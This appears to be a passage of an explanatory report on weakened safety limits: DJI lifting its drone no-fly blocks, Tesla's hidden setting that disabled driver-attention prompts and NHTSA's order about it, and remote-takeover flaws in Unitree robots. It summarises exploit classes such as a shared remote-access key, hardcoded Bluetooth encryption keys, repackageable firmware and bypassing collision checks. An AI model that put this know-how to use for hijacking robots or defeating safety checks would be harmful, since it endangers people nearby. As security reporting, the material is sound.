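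Updates are a weak remedy for a flaw that the owner wants to keep. A factory has good reason to install an update that keeps intruders out of its robot arms, but a pilot who wants to fly higher has a reason to refuse an update that restores the limit. A manufacturer can make a drone reject old firmware, but then honest owners cannot return to an earlier version if a new one is faulty. There is no public count of modified drones.

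### From blocks to warnings

DJI began to withdraw the block on 4 January 2024 in ten European countries, including Britain, France and Germany, according to DJI (2024). It extended the change to Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and to the rest of the European Union in January 2025.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map of the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, and turned restricted zones into enhanced warning zones (DJI, 2025). It began making the same change in all remaining countries on 17 November 2025, starting with consumer and enterprise drones. Agricultural drones were to follow from December, and DJI planned to retire the unlock service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

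DJI did remove its no-fly blocks in the United States. In the forum thread *DJI Unlock Request Rejected*, a member in Utah with the username "zone" reports asking for an unlock and being told that DJI no longer limited the drone there. Drone Pilot Ground School's training page *DJI FlySafe & Geo Zones*, dated April 2026, also describes the American blocks as gone. As of October 2026, DJI does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it has closed the unlock service.

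Sources disagree about whether the 2024 change kept compulsory no-fly zones around British airports. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* mentions reports that it did, but heliguy's map of Gatwick after the change shows only an enhanced warning zone, and a pilot in the forum thread *Hampton Court Palace FRZ?* describes flying near an airport after ticking a box. The same thread reports a block at Hampton Court Palace and restricted zones over the Sellafield nuclear site and a prison. A few blocks therefore seem to have survived for a time, but probably not at most airports.

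Some older models were an exception too. According to heliguy, their owners still had to request an unlock for a restricted zone but no longer had to send proof of permission. In its November 2025 announcement, DJI did not explain what these owners should do once the service closes.

### Whether the manufacturer or the pilot should keep a drone out

DJI argues that the pilot is responsible for where a drone flies. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, points out that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from flying anywhere. But a Cessna pilot needs a licence and many hours of training, while Welsh told Hollister, in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, that a customer could buy one of DJI's early drones in a shop and be flying it within 30 minutes.

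Regulators also had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory, but the FAA confirmed to The Verge that it does not require it. According to DJI, the FAA chose other measures instead, including training and Remote ID, a signal that a drone broadcasts in flight to identify itself and give its operator's location. DJI told The Verge that Remote ID gives the authorities the tools to enforce the existing rules.

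Another problem was that DJI had based its airport zones on a template from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and they did not always match the FAA's zones. A pilot could get automatic FAA approval almost immediately and still have to wait for DJI. Welsh estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof survey could need both approvals. This is a good argument for using the FAA's map, but DJI could have done that and kept the lock. If the FAA had shared its approvals, the software might have unlocked the drone automatically.

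DJI also had to pay people to review the requests. Welsh said this burden had been "growing exponentially", but denied that saving money was the main motive. Some critics suspected the change was retaliation for a possible US ban on DJI's new products. The company denied this, and it had made the same change in Europe a year earlier, which supports its account.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, was among the critics. In posts quoted by Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" over the years that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. His posts did not set out the evidence, but DJI used to make a similar claim. In its unlocking guide, the company called safety measures such as geofencing a big reason why the skies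 had remained safe. In its 2025 statement, it insisted that the system had only ever been educational, even though it could prevent a drone from taking off.

Remote ID can help the police find a pilot, but only if someone is receiving the signal, and unlike a block, it does not keep the drone out of restricted airspace. Drones under 250 grams need not broadcast it. One of these, a DJI model, hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025 and damaged its wing. DJI later told Hollister that it had given the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping details, and that it did not know whether the drone had been broadcasting. According to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), the pilot received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine.

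The collision happened four days before DJI lifted its American blocks, so it shows a weakness of the old system and is not evidence against the change. DJI had covered the fires only with a zone that pilots could unlock themselves, because firefighters fly drones there too, and a drone had to connect to the internet to receive the zone.

Welsh also argued that geofencing was "never going to stop a bad actor", since a determined pilot can keep a drone from detecting its location. He is right, but many intruders are not determined. DVIDS's *Busy airspace* (2026), an article on wildfires from a US military news service, sorts the pilots who fly over them into criminal, careless and clueless. A block works best on the clueless and probably stops many of the careless. Its value depends on the size of these two groups, but there appears to be no public breakdown. The defence for one pilot who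 pleaded guilty argued that DJI's geofencing had failed to stop him, according to DroneXL (2026). That is a poor legal defence, but it suggests that some pilots assumed they were allowed to fly anywhere the lock didn't stop them.

DJI's case is weakest for the most sensitive sites. Hollister asked why the company had not kept the block at places such as the White House, where few pilots have any lawful reason to fly. Welsh replied that DJI had considered this but decided that keeping the block there would still take responsibility away from the operator. His colleague Wayne Baker, who works with police and fire services, added that military bases put up their own fences and do not expect carmakers to do it. But stopping drones is harder than fencing out cars, because it takes detection equipment and, in many countries, special legal powers.

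### Emergency work and position errors

Pilots had their own safety reasons for wanting the lock removed, much as some factory workers say they cannot do a job with the guard in place. Baker described police searching for an autistic child in bad weather, with no time to send DJI their permissions. A commenter quoted by Sophos News, who claimed to fly for the police, complained of waiting five days for approval. DJI's long-term certificates helped, but Baker said pilots still had problems when they went to help in another area or changed their login.

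Neither Baker nor Welsh could point to a death or injury caused by such a delay. Baker thought one could reasonably infer that delays had reduced somebody's chances, which is plausible given how often the police and fire services use drones. That supports giving those services a faster unlock, but DJI removed the block for everyone, including people who fly over fires to watch. When firefighters see an unauthorised drone, the fire manager has to ground all the aircraft working on that fire, so removing the block can also delay emergency crews.

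Geofencing can also fail because the drone's measured position is wrong. Tall buildings can reflect satellite signals and shift that position, so a drone just outside a zone may register as inside it. Under DJI's rules it would then start to land, perhaps over water or a road, and the pilot could not make it climb. The map of restricted zones can be wrong as well. DJI's website had a form for reporting sites that had closed or did not exist, and the pilot at Hampton Court found a "temporary" restriction that was due to last two years.

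These errors are a reason to let the pilot override an automatic landing. They are a weaker reason to remove the no-fly limit, because most position errors are small compared with the zone around an airport, and wrongly blocking take-off delays the pilot but hurts nobody. A modified drone may also be less safe in other ways, as Struwe warned. A compromise would have been to block take-off inside a zone but let the pilot of a drone already in the air choose where to land it.

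### Intrusions before and after the change

If the American lock had prevented many intrusions, reports should have risen after January 2025. The FAA collects reports of drone sightings near airports from pilots, the public and the police. Airspace Watch (2025) gives the FAA's count for the first quarter of 2025 and the increase over the year before. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives the later counts.

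| Quarter | Reported sightings near US airports |
|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | about 327 (calculated from the 25.6% rise) |
| January to March 2025 | 411 |
| April to June 2025 | 617 |
| January to March 2026 | 320 |
| April to June 2026 | 601 |

Reports rose in the quarter when DJI lifted the block, but by early 2026 they were back to about the level of early 2024, when the block was still in force. They nearly doubled between the first two quarters of 2026, but they rise like this when the weather gets warmer, and the spring figure was slightly lower than in 2025. Local trends may differ, and ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) reports a rise in sightings in restricted airspace around the city.

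The counts cannot isolate the effect of DJI's decision. A sighting is a report of something that looked like a drone, usually without the make, and the total also depends on how many people are flying drones and how many are watching the sky. The Debrief mentions the wave of mysterious drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024, which may have made people more likely to report drones in the following months. The steady totals are some evidence against a very large effect, but they could easily hide a moderate one.

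The wildfire figures are no clearer. DVIDS counts 218 drone sightings over American wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 over seven years, and 184 of the 218 came from the Los Angeles fires. Those fires burned both before and after 13 January. After the collision, the FBI and local agencies set up a team with detection equipment, which recorded 49 detections and intercepts in a single day. More searching would have produced more sightings even if the number of drones had stayed the same.

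Remote ID receivers give better data because they record individual drones. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, used them near airports and found drones flying above the 400-foot ceiling and close to airfields. It expressed concern about the end of DJI's geofencing. The receivers had limited range, and the researchers had restricted access to the largest airports. DroneXL (2026) cites ASSURE's finding that 58% of flights in the FAA's mapped areas around airports were above the permitted height, and connects this with the loss of geofencing. But that figure is from after the change, and judging the change's effect would require a comparable figure from before it. DJI's old zones also did not match the FAA's map, so they would not have prevented all of those flights.

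DJI's own claim that the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk" is no better supported, as the company published no figures with it. When The Verge asked whether DJI had run a risk analysis beforehand, the company did not mention one in its answer.

A better test is possible because DJI made the change at different times in different countries. Researchers could compare intrusions in Germany, where the change came in January 2024, with those in Estonia, where it came that June. They could also compare DJI drones with other makes near the same airport. No such study appears to be public as of October 2026.

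Without a lock, the FAA depends more on punishment. AVweb's *FAA Tightens Drone Enforcement* reports fines of up to about $36,000 between 2023 and 2025, and a new policy for 2026 that requires legal action when a drone endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions, with penalties of up to $75,000 per violation. In The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*, experts propose automatic tickets for offenders, like those from speed cameras. They also want the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to use geofencing, which would restore the block that DJI dropped and extend it to DJI's competitors.

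## Tesla's hidden setting for driver checks

Like DJI's desktop program, Tesla's car software contained a setting hidden from customers. It turned off the prompts that check whether the driver is paying attention. An independent researcher described it in June 2023, and the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered Tesla to explain it. Tesla replied on time but asked NHTSA to keep the whole reply confidential. The public still does not know how many cars had the setting or why they had it.

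### How the car checks its driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. Both are "Level 2" systems on the engineering body SAE's automation scale, which means the driver has to supervise them constantly. The check on the driver's attention is therefore a safety function, because if it fails, there may be nobody watching when the software misses a stopped lorry.

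The older check measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel pulls it slightly to one side, and the car prompts the driver if it detects no torque for some time. According to Fortune (2023), the prompt starts as a symbol and flashing on the screen, then escalates to a beep. A driver who still does not respond can lose access to the system for several weeks. Newer cars also have a cabin camera that tracks whether the driver is looking ahead.

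Neither sensor measures attention directly. The torque sensor detects only a force on the wheel, which could come from the hand of a driver who is reading a phone, and the camera needs a clear view of the driver's face. Switching the system off at motorway speed is unsafe unless somebody takes over, so the warnings have to come first.

### What the researcher found

The researcher, an anonymous Tesla owner known online as "green", nicknamed the setting "Elon mode" after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Inquirer Technology's *Hacker Discovers "Elon Mode" In Tesla Cars* quotes a post in which he wrote that the mode had no "nags", the owners' word for the prompts, and braked less intensely. He drove nearly 600 miles with it, and Electrek (2023) reports that he had about two hours of footage with no prompts.

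CarExpert notes that his car was a 2020 Model X without a cabin camera, so the drive showed that the setting removed the torque prompts, but not how it would affect the camera check in a newer car.

Musk had already promised fewer prompts. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Musk agreed with a Twitter user who wanted to drop them for drivers with over 10,000 miles of FSD experience, and that NHTSA was looking into this by January 2023. The hidden setting could have been a trial of that plan, a tool for engineers, or both.

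Teslarati, a news site generally friendly to Tesla, called NHTSA's later concern a misunderstanding because it had taken a hacker to turn the setting on. That fairly addresses the fear that ordinary drivers would find it in a menu, but the researcher was an owner using his own car, so whatever barrier Tesla had put around the setting had failed at least once.

### The order of July 2023

On 26 July, NHTSA (2023) sent Tesla a letter and a "special order", a legally binding demand for information. The agency was concerned that Tesla had put the setting into customers' cars, and that more drivers would try to activate it now that they knew it existed.

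The order contained ten requests. NHTSA asked when Tesla had introduced the software to its engineering cars and then to customers' cars, and how many cars were in each group. Tesla had to describe how to turn the setting on and off, how long Autopilot would then run without a prompt, and what else changed in the car. It also had to justify installing the software in customers' cars and disclose any plans to enable it in those cars within a year. The remaining requests covered lessons learned, documents on the setting's purpose, test plans for engineering staff, and reports of crashes and near-misses.

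NHTSA asked how many cars contained the setting and, separately, how many had it turned on. A car can contain the code for years without anyone using it. CleanTechnica (2023) wrote that owners may have had the setting enabled without their knowledge, but NHTSA's letter contains no evidence of that.

Tesla had until 25 August to reply, and a responsible officer had to swear that the answers were complete and correct. Tesla could be fined up to $26,315 a day if it failed to respond fully, up to a maximum of $131,564,183. Reaching that maximum would have taken more than 13 years, so the fines alone put little pressure on a company of its size. Falsifying or withholding information carried a more serious criminal penalty of up to 15 years in prison.

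The public learned of the order on 29 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023). Tesla had already replied by then. NHTSA's one-paragraph memo, *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023), records that the reply arrived on the day of the deadline and that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, so there is no public version.

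Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since publishing instructions for turning the setting on would help people misuse it, but disclosing the number of cars and the reason for the setting would not. Tesla has made similar requests in a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that NHTSA's page for that investigation had 55 documents, nearly all either fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

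### The recall and NHTSA's review of it

The order was part of a wider investigation of Autopilot that NHTSA had opened in August 2021. In October 2023, NHTSA began meeting with Tesla to discuss the agency's concerns, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of about 2.03 million cars. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". There appears to be no public evidence on whether the hidden setting influenced the recall.

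NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the recall's five changes without mentioning the setting. Tesla made the warnings larger on some models, and made the checks stricter just after a driver switches on Autopilot and when the car is near traffic controls away from motorways. It also offered a simpler way to switch on Autopilot and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers whose inattention had repeatedly forced the system off.

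The weakness of the ordinary check, which applied to every driver, was probably a bigger danger than the hidden setting. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 150 m in five seconds, and an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops in about 110 m. Yet the drivers in these crashes had satisfied the checks Tesla used at the time. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use very freely.

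Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées* links 467 crashes and 14 deaths in 2024 to misuse. NHTSA's analysis gives the same totals, but for January 2018 to August 2023. In 145 of those crashes, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, which makes inattention a less obvious cause.

NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall, but opened a review of the recall itself on 25 April 2024 (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Cars with the update had already been in twenty crashes. When engineers at NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began. Drivers could also reverse the simpler activation method from a menu, even while driving.

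By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). If the checks are still too weak, owners refusing the update cannot be the main reason, though it may have been with DJI's drones. As of November 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published the result of its review. The review leaves out FSD, which the researcher was using when he tested the hidden setting.

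### Defeat devices and official updates

A driver can avoid the prompts without the hidden setting by giving the steering-wheel sensor a false signal, much as a factory worker tapes over a gate switch. In 2018, NHTSA acted against a device made for this purpose.

Drivers now also try to fool the camera, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* reports. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television at the wheel. In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the checks with the camera blocked or with drivers in hats and sunglasses. He cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping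 Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos are good evidence that the checks can fail, but not of how often they do.

A recent crash may be an example. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

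Tesla can also relax the checks openly, through a software update. Musk has claimed that version 14.3.3 of FSD prompts drivers less, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that version 15, which reached its first customers in November 2026, makes the attention check less strict in the faster driving profiles. The update may also strengthen part of the safeguard, because Tesla expects the camera check to work more often for drivers in hats and sunglasses.

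| | Hidden setting | Defeat device | Official update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who weakens the check | Tesla, or someone who gets into the car's software | The driver | Tesla |
| How | The prompts stop | The sensor receives a false signal | The car tolerates more inattention |
| Who can know about it | Tesla, and NHTSA since 2023 | The driver | Anyone who reads the release notes |
| Situation in 2025 and 2026 | No public news found | Drivers increasingly target the camera | FSD prompts less in some conditions |

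The case for fewer prompts is that the software has improved. Tesla counts about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with 2.0 million for its cars driven manually with active safety features on, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Nobody has independently audited these figures. They come from drives before version 15 and measure the software together with a supervising driver, so even if accurate, they cannot show how safe the software would be with less supervision. Drivers also tend to become less vigilant as the software gets better.

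A regulator can at least examine a change made openly. In Europe, the rule for such systems, R171, requires the car to monitor the driver's gaze, gestures and head position and to escalate its warnings. France's transport minister objected in July 2026 that FSD's monitoring was inadequate. But outsiders may not see the evidence in Europe either. Popa (2026) notes in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file for its European approval sealed.

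### When a test setting would be acceptable

Engineers have good reasons to drive without prompts. For example, they have to turn off the torque check to test whether a camera could replace it. The prompts may also create a risk, because they tell the driver to pull on the wheel, and pulling too hard switches off Autopilot's steering. NHTSA counted 111 crashes in which drivers had apparently cancelled the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, though it did not attribute them to prompts.

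These reasons apply to Tesla's own test cars. They do not explain why a customer's car should have the setting, which is the part NHTSA told Tesla to justify. A manufacturer might include the code in customers' cars so that its engineers test exactly the software customers drive, but the car could require a signed permit for that particular vehicle before running the code, like DJI's certificates for restricted zones. An owner might still get around this check, so leaving the setting out of customers' software is safer, even if the test and customer versions then differ slightly.

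A permit should also expire, perhaps at the end of each test drive, so that nobody later borrows or buys a car with the prompts off. The car should log every use of the setting and who approved it, and keep a copy of the log on board. Tesla's remote data would not be enough, because NHTSA found that the company does not learn of every Autopilot crash. The car may have no mobile signal, or the crash may break its antenna.

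Test drivers need training, but training is not enough, because trained people also lose concentration and other road users have not agreed to take part in the test. A test car on a motorway cannot move slowly, as a robot arm does in maintenance mode, so it needs a different safeguard, such as a second engineer who watches the driver. The cabin camera could also keep recording lapses of attention while the prompts are off.

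Finally, the manufacturer should tell the regulator before it uses the setting on public roads. NHTSA wrote in July 2023 that it had "recently" become aware of Tesla's configuration, which suggests that the agency learned of it from the researcher's posts. With earlier notice, NHTSA could have asked its questions before the software reached customers. The agency could also have published the number of cars, the purpose and any crashes without revealing how to turn the setting on. Because Tesla's reply is confidential, the researcher's drive is the main public evidence on whether Tesla met any of these conditions, and it shows that the setting did not stay within Tesla's test fleet.

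## Unitree robots: remote access, shared keys and collision checks in software

Unitree Robotics is a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. Its customers include universities and at least one police force. Between March 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four sets of flaws in its robots. Three of them let an outsider take control of a robot, and the fourth let anyone alter its firmware. Such flaws are especially serious in a walking robot because it falls over if someone cuts its power, so more of its safety depends on software that an intruder could change.

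In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, says that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Other manufacturers' robots may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

### The Go1's remote-access service

Every time a Go1 robot dog started, it launched a program for a commercial remote-access service called CloudSail. The service creates a tunnel, a private link between two computers over the internet. Firewalls usually block connections started from outside but allow those started from inside, so a tunnel can reach a robot behind a firewall. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the robot and then use it to get into the owner's network.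 Unitree's documentation did not mention the service, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the service while working on their own Go1s. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that they tested it on each other's robots. Anyone who found a public web interface could, without logging in, see where Go1s were and watch live video from those online. If the owner had kept the default password, an intruder could also control the robot. The researchers found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point.

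Unitree had received a public warning about a suspected backdoor in December 2023, but it acted only after the researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said it changed the management key on 24 March and closed the service on 29 March. AHA! says the key was withdrawn on 23 March, and advises owners to disable the program on the robot because a new key from the manufacturer would make the robot vulnerable again.

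According to Unitree, hackers had illegally obtained the management key and used it to control customers' robots and watch their video. The company did not identify the hackers or any affected customer, so it may have been describing the researchers' own tests. Unitree argued that the loss of the key had nothing to do with its security, because the cloud provider issued and stored the key. But Unitree had chosen the provider and set the program to start automatically. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* notes that all three versions of the Go1, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, contained the same service. A separate key for each robot would have limited the damage from the theft of any one key.

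### Deliberate backdoor or careless engineering

Unitree calls the service a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor, which it says must be hidden and intentional. It points out that owners could log in with the default password and see the program's files. It also says that the service was only meant to demonstrate remote control, and that a Go1 is offline unless its owner connects it. US congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the service an "intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had intended to spy on customers or had been sloppy.

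The evidence for a deliberate backdoor is that Unitree did not document the service, made it start automatically and left it running for more than a year after the first warning. But a company that added a demonstration feature in 2021 and then neglected it could have done the same. Carelessness seems more likely, because someone who plants secret access usually wants to keep everyone else out. The altered code in Juniper's firewalls let only someone who knew a secret number decrypt the traffic, while anyone who found the Go1's web interface could see its video. This difference is not proof of carelessness, because a spy might prefer a backdoor that looks like a mistake.

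The immediate risk to the owner is the same whether or not Unitree intended the service as a backdoor, because anyone with the key can control the robot, including Unitree staff, the cloud provider's staff or someone who stole the key. In either case, the remedy is to disable the service. Intent matters more when the owner decides whether to trust Unitree's next update, because a company that planted one backdoor could plant another and hide it better.

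The data that newer models send is also disputed. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches found undisclosed transmissions, which could include sound, images and maps of the surroundings, to servers in China. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Unitree said a connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country.

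### A wireless flaw in four models

When the Go1 findings appeared, Unitree said its newer robots used a more secure system. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a flaw in four of those robots: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes that the four models share firmware, which explains why one error affected them all.

Owners use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to give a new robot the details of their Wi-Fi network. The encryption keys meant to protect this step were built into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. The robots also did not check the data they received, so an intruder within Bluetooth range could run commands with full rights.

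The researchers' published test only restarted a robot, which was enough to show that an intruder's command would run. They also described more serious possible attacks, such as installing software that sends out data and blocks updates, or using one robot to infect others.

Infection could spread between robots because each can use its Bluetooth radio to attack the next. A firewall would not help, since the signals never cross the owner's network. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives the Bluetooth range as about 30 m. If ten vulnerable robots stood in a line, 25 m apart, an intruder 30 m from the first could in principle reach the last, 255 m away.

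Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025. They exchanged some messages but made little progress. The company stopped answering in July, and the two researchers decided to publish. They had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but received no reply.

On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It also said its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the customer authorises it. Working offline gives little protection against this flaw, because the attack used Bluetooth, not the internet. About a year later, Humanoid Guide, citing Tech Times, reported that independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware fix.

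Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot "to secure it for real".

### Firmware that anyone can repackage

In February 2026 Makris and AHA! disclosed a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. The company encrypts them, but AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that anyone can work out the key from the update file and numbers stored in the robot's software. The same key encrypts and decrypts an update, so someone who has it can decrypt the file, change the firmware and encrypt it again. The robot cannot distinguish the result from a genuine update. AHA! suggests using digital signatures instead.

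*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) had described a related weakness in the G1, whose proprietary encryption also relied on keys that never changed. Both systems could keep data from a casual reader, but not from someone who studied the software closely.

Makris released a tool for unpacking and rebuilding updates. With access to a robot, a person could use altered firmware to replace its operating system, destroy it or install a backdoor that survives later updates. But the advisory also states that no publicly documented way then existed to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, and NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) repeats this. At that point the weakness was probably most useful to people who already had a robot. An owner might use it to remove an unwanted remote-access program or loosen a safety limit, as some drone pilots did with their drones.

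NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), published that month, describes another flaw, which could let an intruder make the Go2 run a program with full rights, even after restarts. This might also have helped the intruder install altered firmware, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the two flaws together.

AHA! published without warning Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. That is understandable after Unitree's silence in 2025, but it meant the tool became public before the company could prepare a fix. Unitree's conduct later in 2026 suggests that a private report might have worked.

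### Full control of the G1 over Bluetooth

The G1 is a humanoid that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent around three months examining it and in August 2026 published two ways of taking control of it. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that one went through the robot's AI chatbot service and required a network connection to the robot. The other started over Bluetooth.

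The Bluetooth method depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave the key needed to connect to a G1 to anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot. A programming error in the robot then let Laflamme run commands with full rights. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this method reached the locomotion computer, which controls the robot's movement.

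Laflamme also showed how one G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes the attack as able to spread "indefinitely", which goes well beyond what that test showed. In a real building, a chain of infections could end at a robot that is switched off, out of range or running different firmware.

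Unitree responded much better this time. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service by early August, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him $5,000 in rewards. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal.

The errors in the robot took longer to fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm any release that fixed the errors. Unitree could correct the cloud service once for all robots, but a firmware fix has to be installed on every G1. The cloud fix stopped strangers from requesting a robot's key, but owners could still get the keys to their own robots. Anyone who already had a key might still be able to use it, unless Unitree changed the keys.

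According to Paganini, Laflamme wrote that an intruder "could" disable "collision detection and other safety checks". Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News reports that Laflamme did this. His inference is reasonable if those checks run on the computer he controlled, but the motors might have their own limits that he could not change. Testing it would require turning off the collision check and seeing whether the robot still stopped for an obstacle.

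Unitree's page for the Go1, an older robot dog, mentions an "autonomous evasion function" and warns that the robot's ultrasonic sensors can interfere with one another. This suggests that software collision checks depend partly on reliable sensor readings. The page also asks users not to make dangerous modifications, but that request does not prevent an intruder from making them.

If the G1's collision check failed, the robot could hurt someone even at walking speed. Under the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a 41 kg robot that hits a person's chest at 1.5 m/s exerts about 1,070 N, nearly four times the 280 N limit for a brief impact. It would have to move at less than 0.39 m/s to stay within the limit. As with the MiR robot, these are rough estimates.

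### The Shanghai demonstration

A demonstration in late 2025 is better evidence that a hijacked humanoid can threaten people. Qu Shipei, a researcher at the security firm Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. According to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red after about a minute, and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist.

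Qu's colleague Xiao said the attacker first takes control of the robot remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. If a robot's collision checks apply only to commands from the official controller, the attack would bypass them too. Yicai Global does not report that the robot hit anyone, and the demonstration did not show which safety checks, if any, were still working.

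*Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, says that a G1 at a Shanghai security conference struck a mannequin over the head after a spoken command. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which relays an Interesting Engineering article, attributes the demonstration to Darknavy and adds that a second robot was taken over within minutes. Both accounts are second-hand, but they may well be correct, since they agree on the blow and fit what Yicai's reporter saw. There appears to be no published eyewitness report of the strike.

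*Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference abstract by Qu, is worded more cautiously, saying that weaknesses in a humanoid's radios, cloud services and AI software "could" let attackers hijack it or use it as a weapon. Unitree is not the only manufacturer affected. Xiao told Yicai Global that his team had gained control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour.

### Why a walking robot is harder to stop safely

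Unlike a factory arm, a humanoid cannot stay standing without power. Its computer keeps it upright by constantly measuring its lean and adjusting its leg motors. Robot dogs can also fall when this balancing stops. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree Go1*, a reseller's guide, warns that a mode for controlling each joint directly bypasses the built-in balancing and makes an unsupported robot fall, and it tells users to hang the robot from a frame first.

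A falling humanoid can be dangerous for anyone nearby. A 41 kg humanoid releases about 200 joules when its centre of mass drops by half a metre. ISO/TS 15066 allows a 15 kg robot arm to hit a person's chest with about 1.6 joules. Only part of the 200 joules would reach a person, but even a small part could exceed that limit. A robot dog is less dangerous because it is lower, though a large one can still trap a foot or a child.

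Designers therefore have several ways to stop a walking robot, and each has a drawback.

| How the robot stops | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Power off at once | A switch that cuts the power | The robot falls |
| Stand still with the power on | Sensors, balancing software and motors | An intruder could make it move again |
| Sit or kneel, then power off | Sensors, balancing software and motors | It takes time, and an intruder could prevent it |
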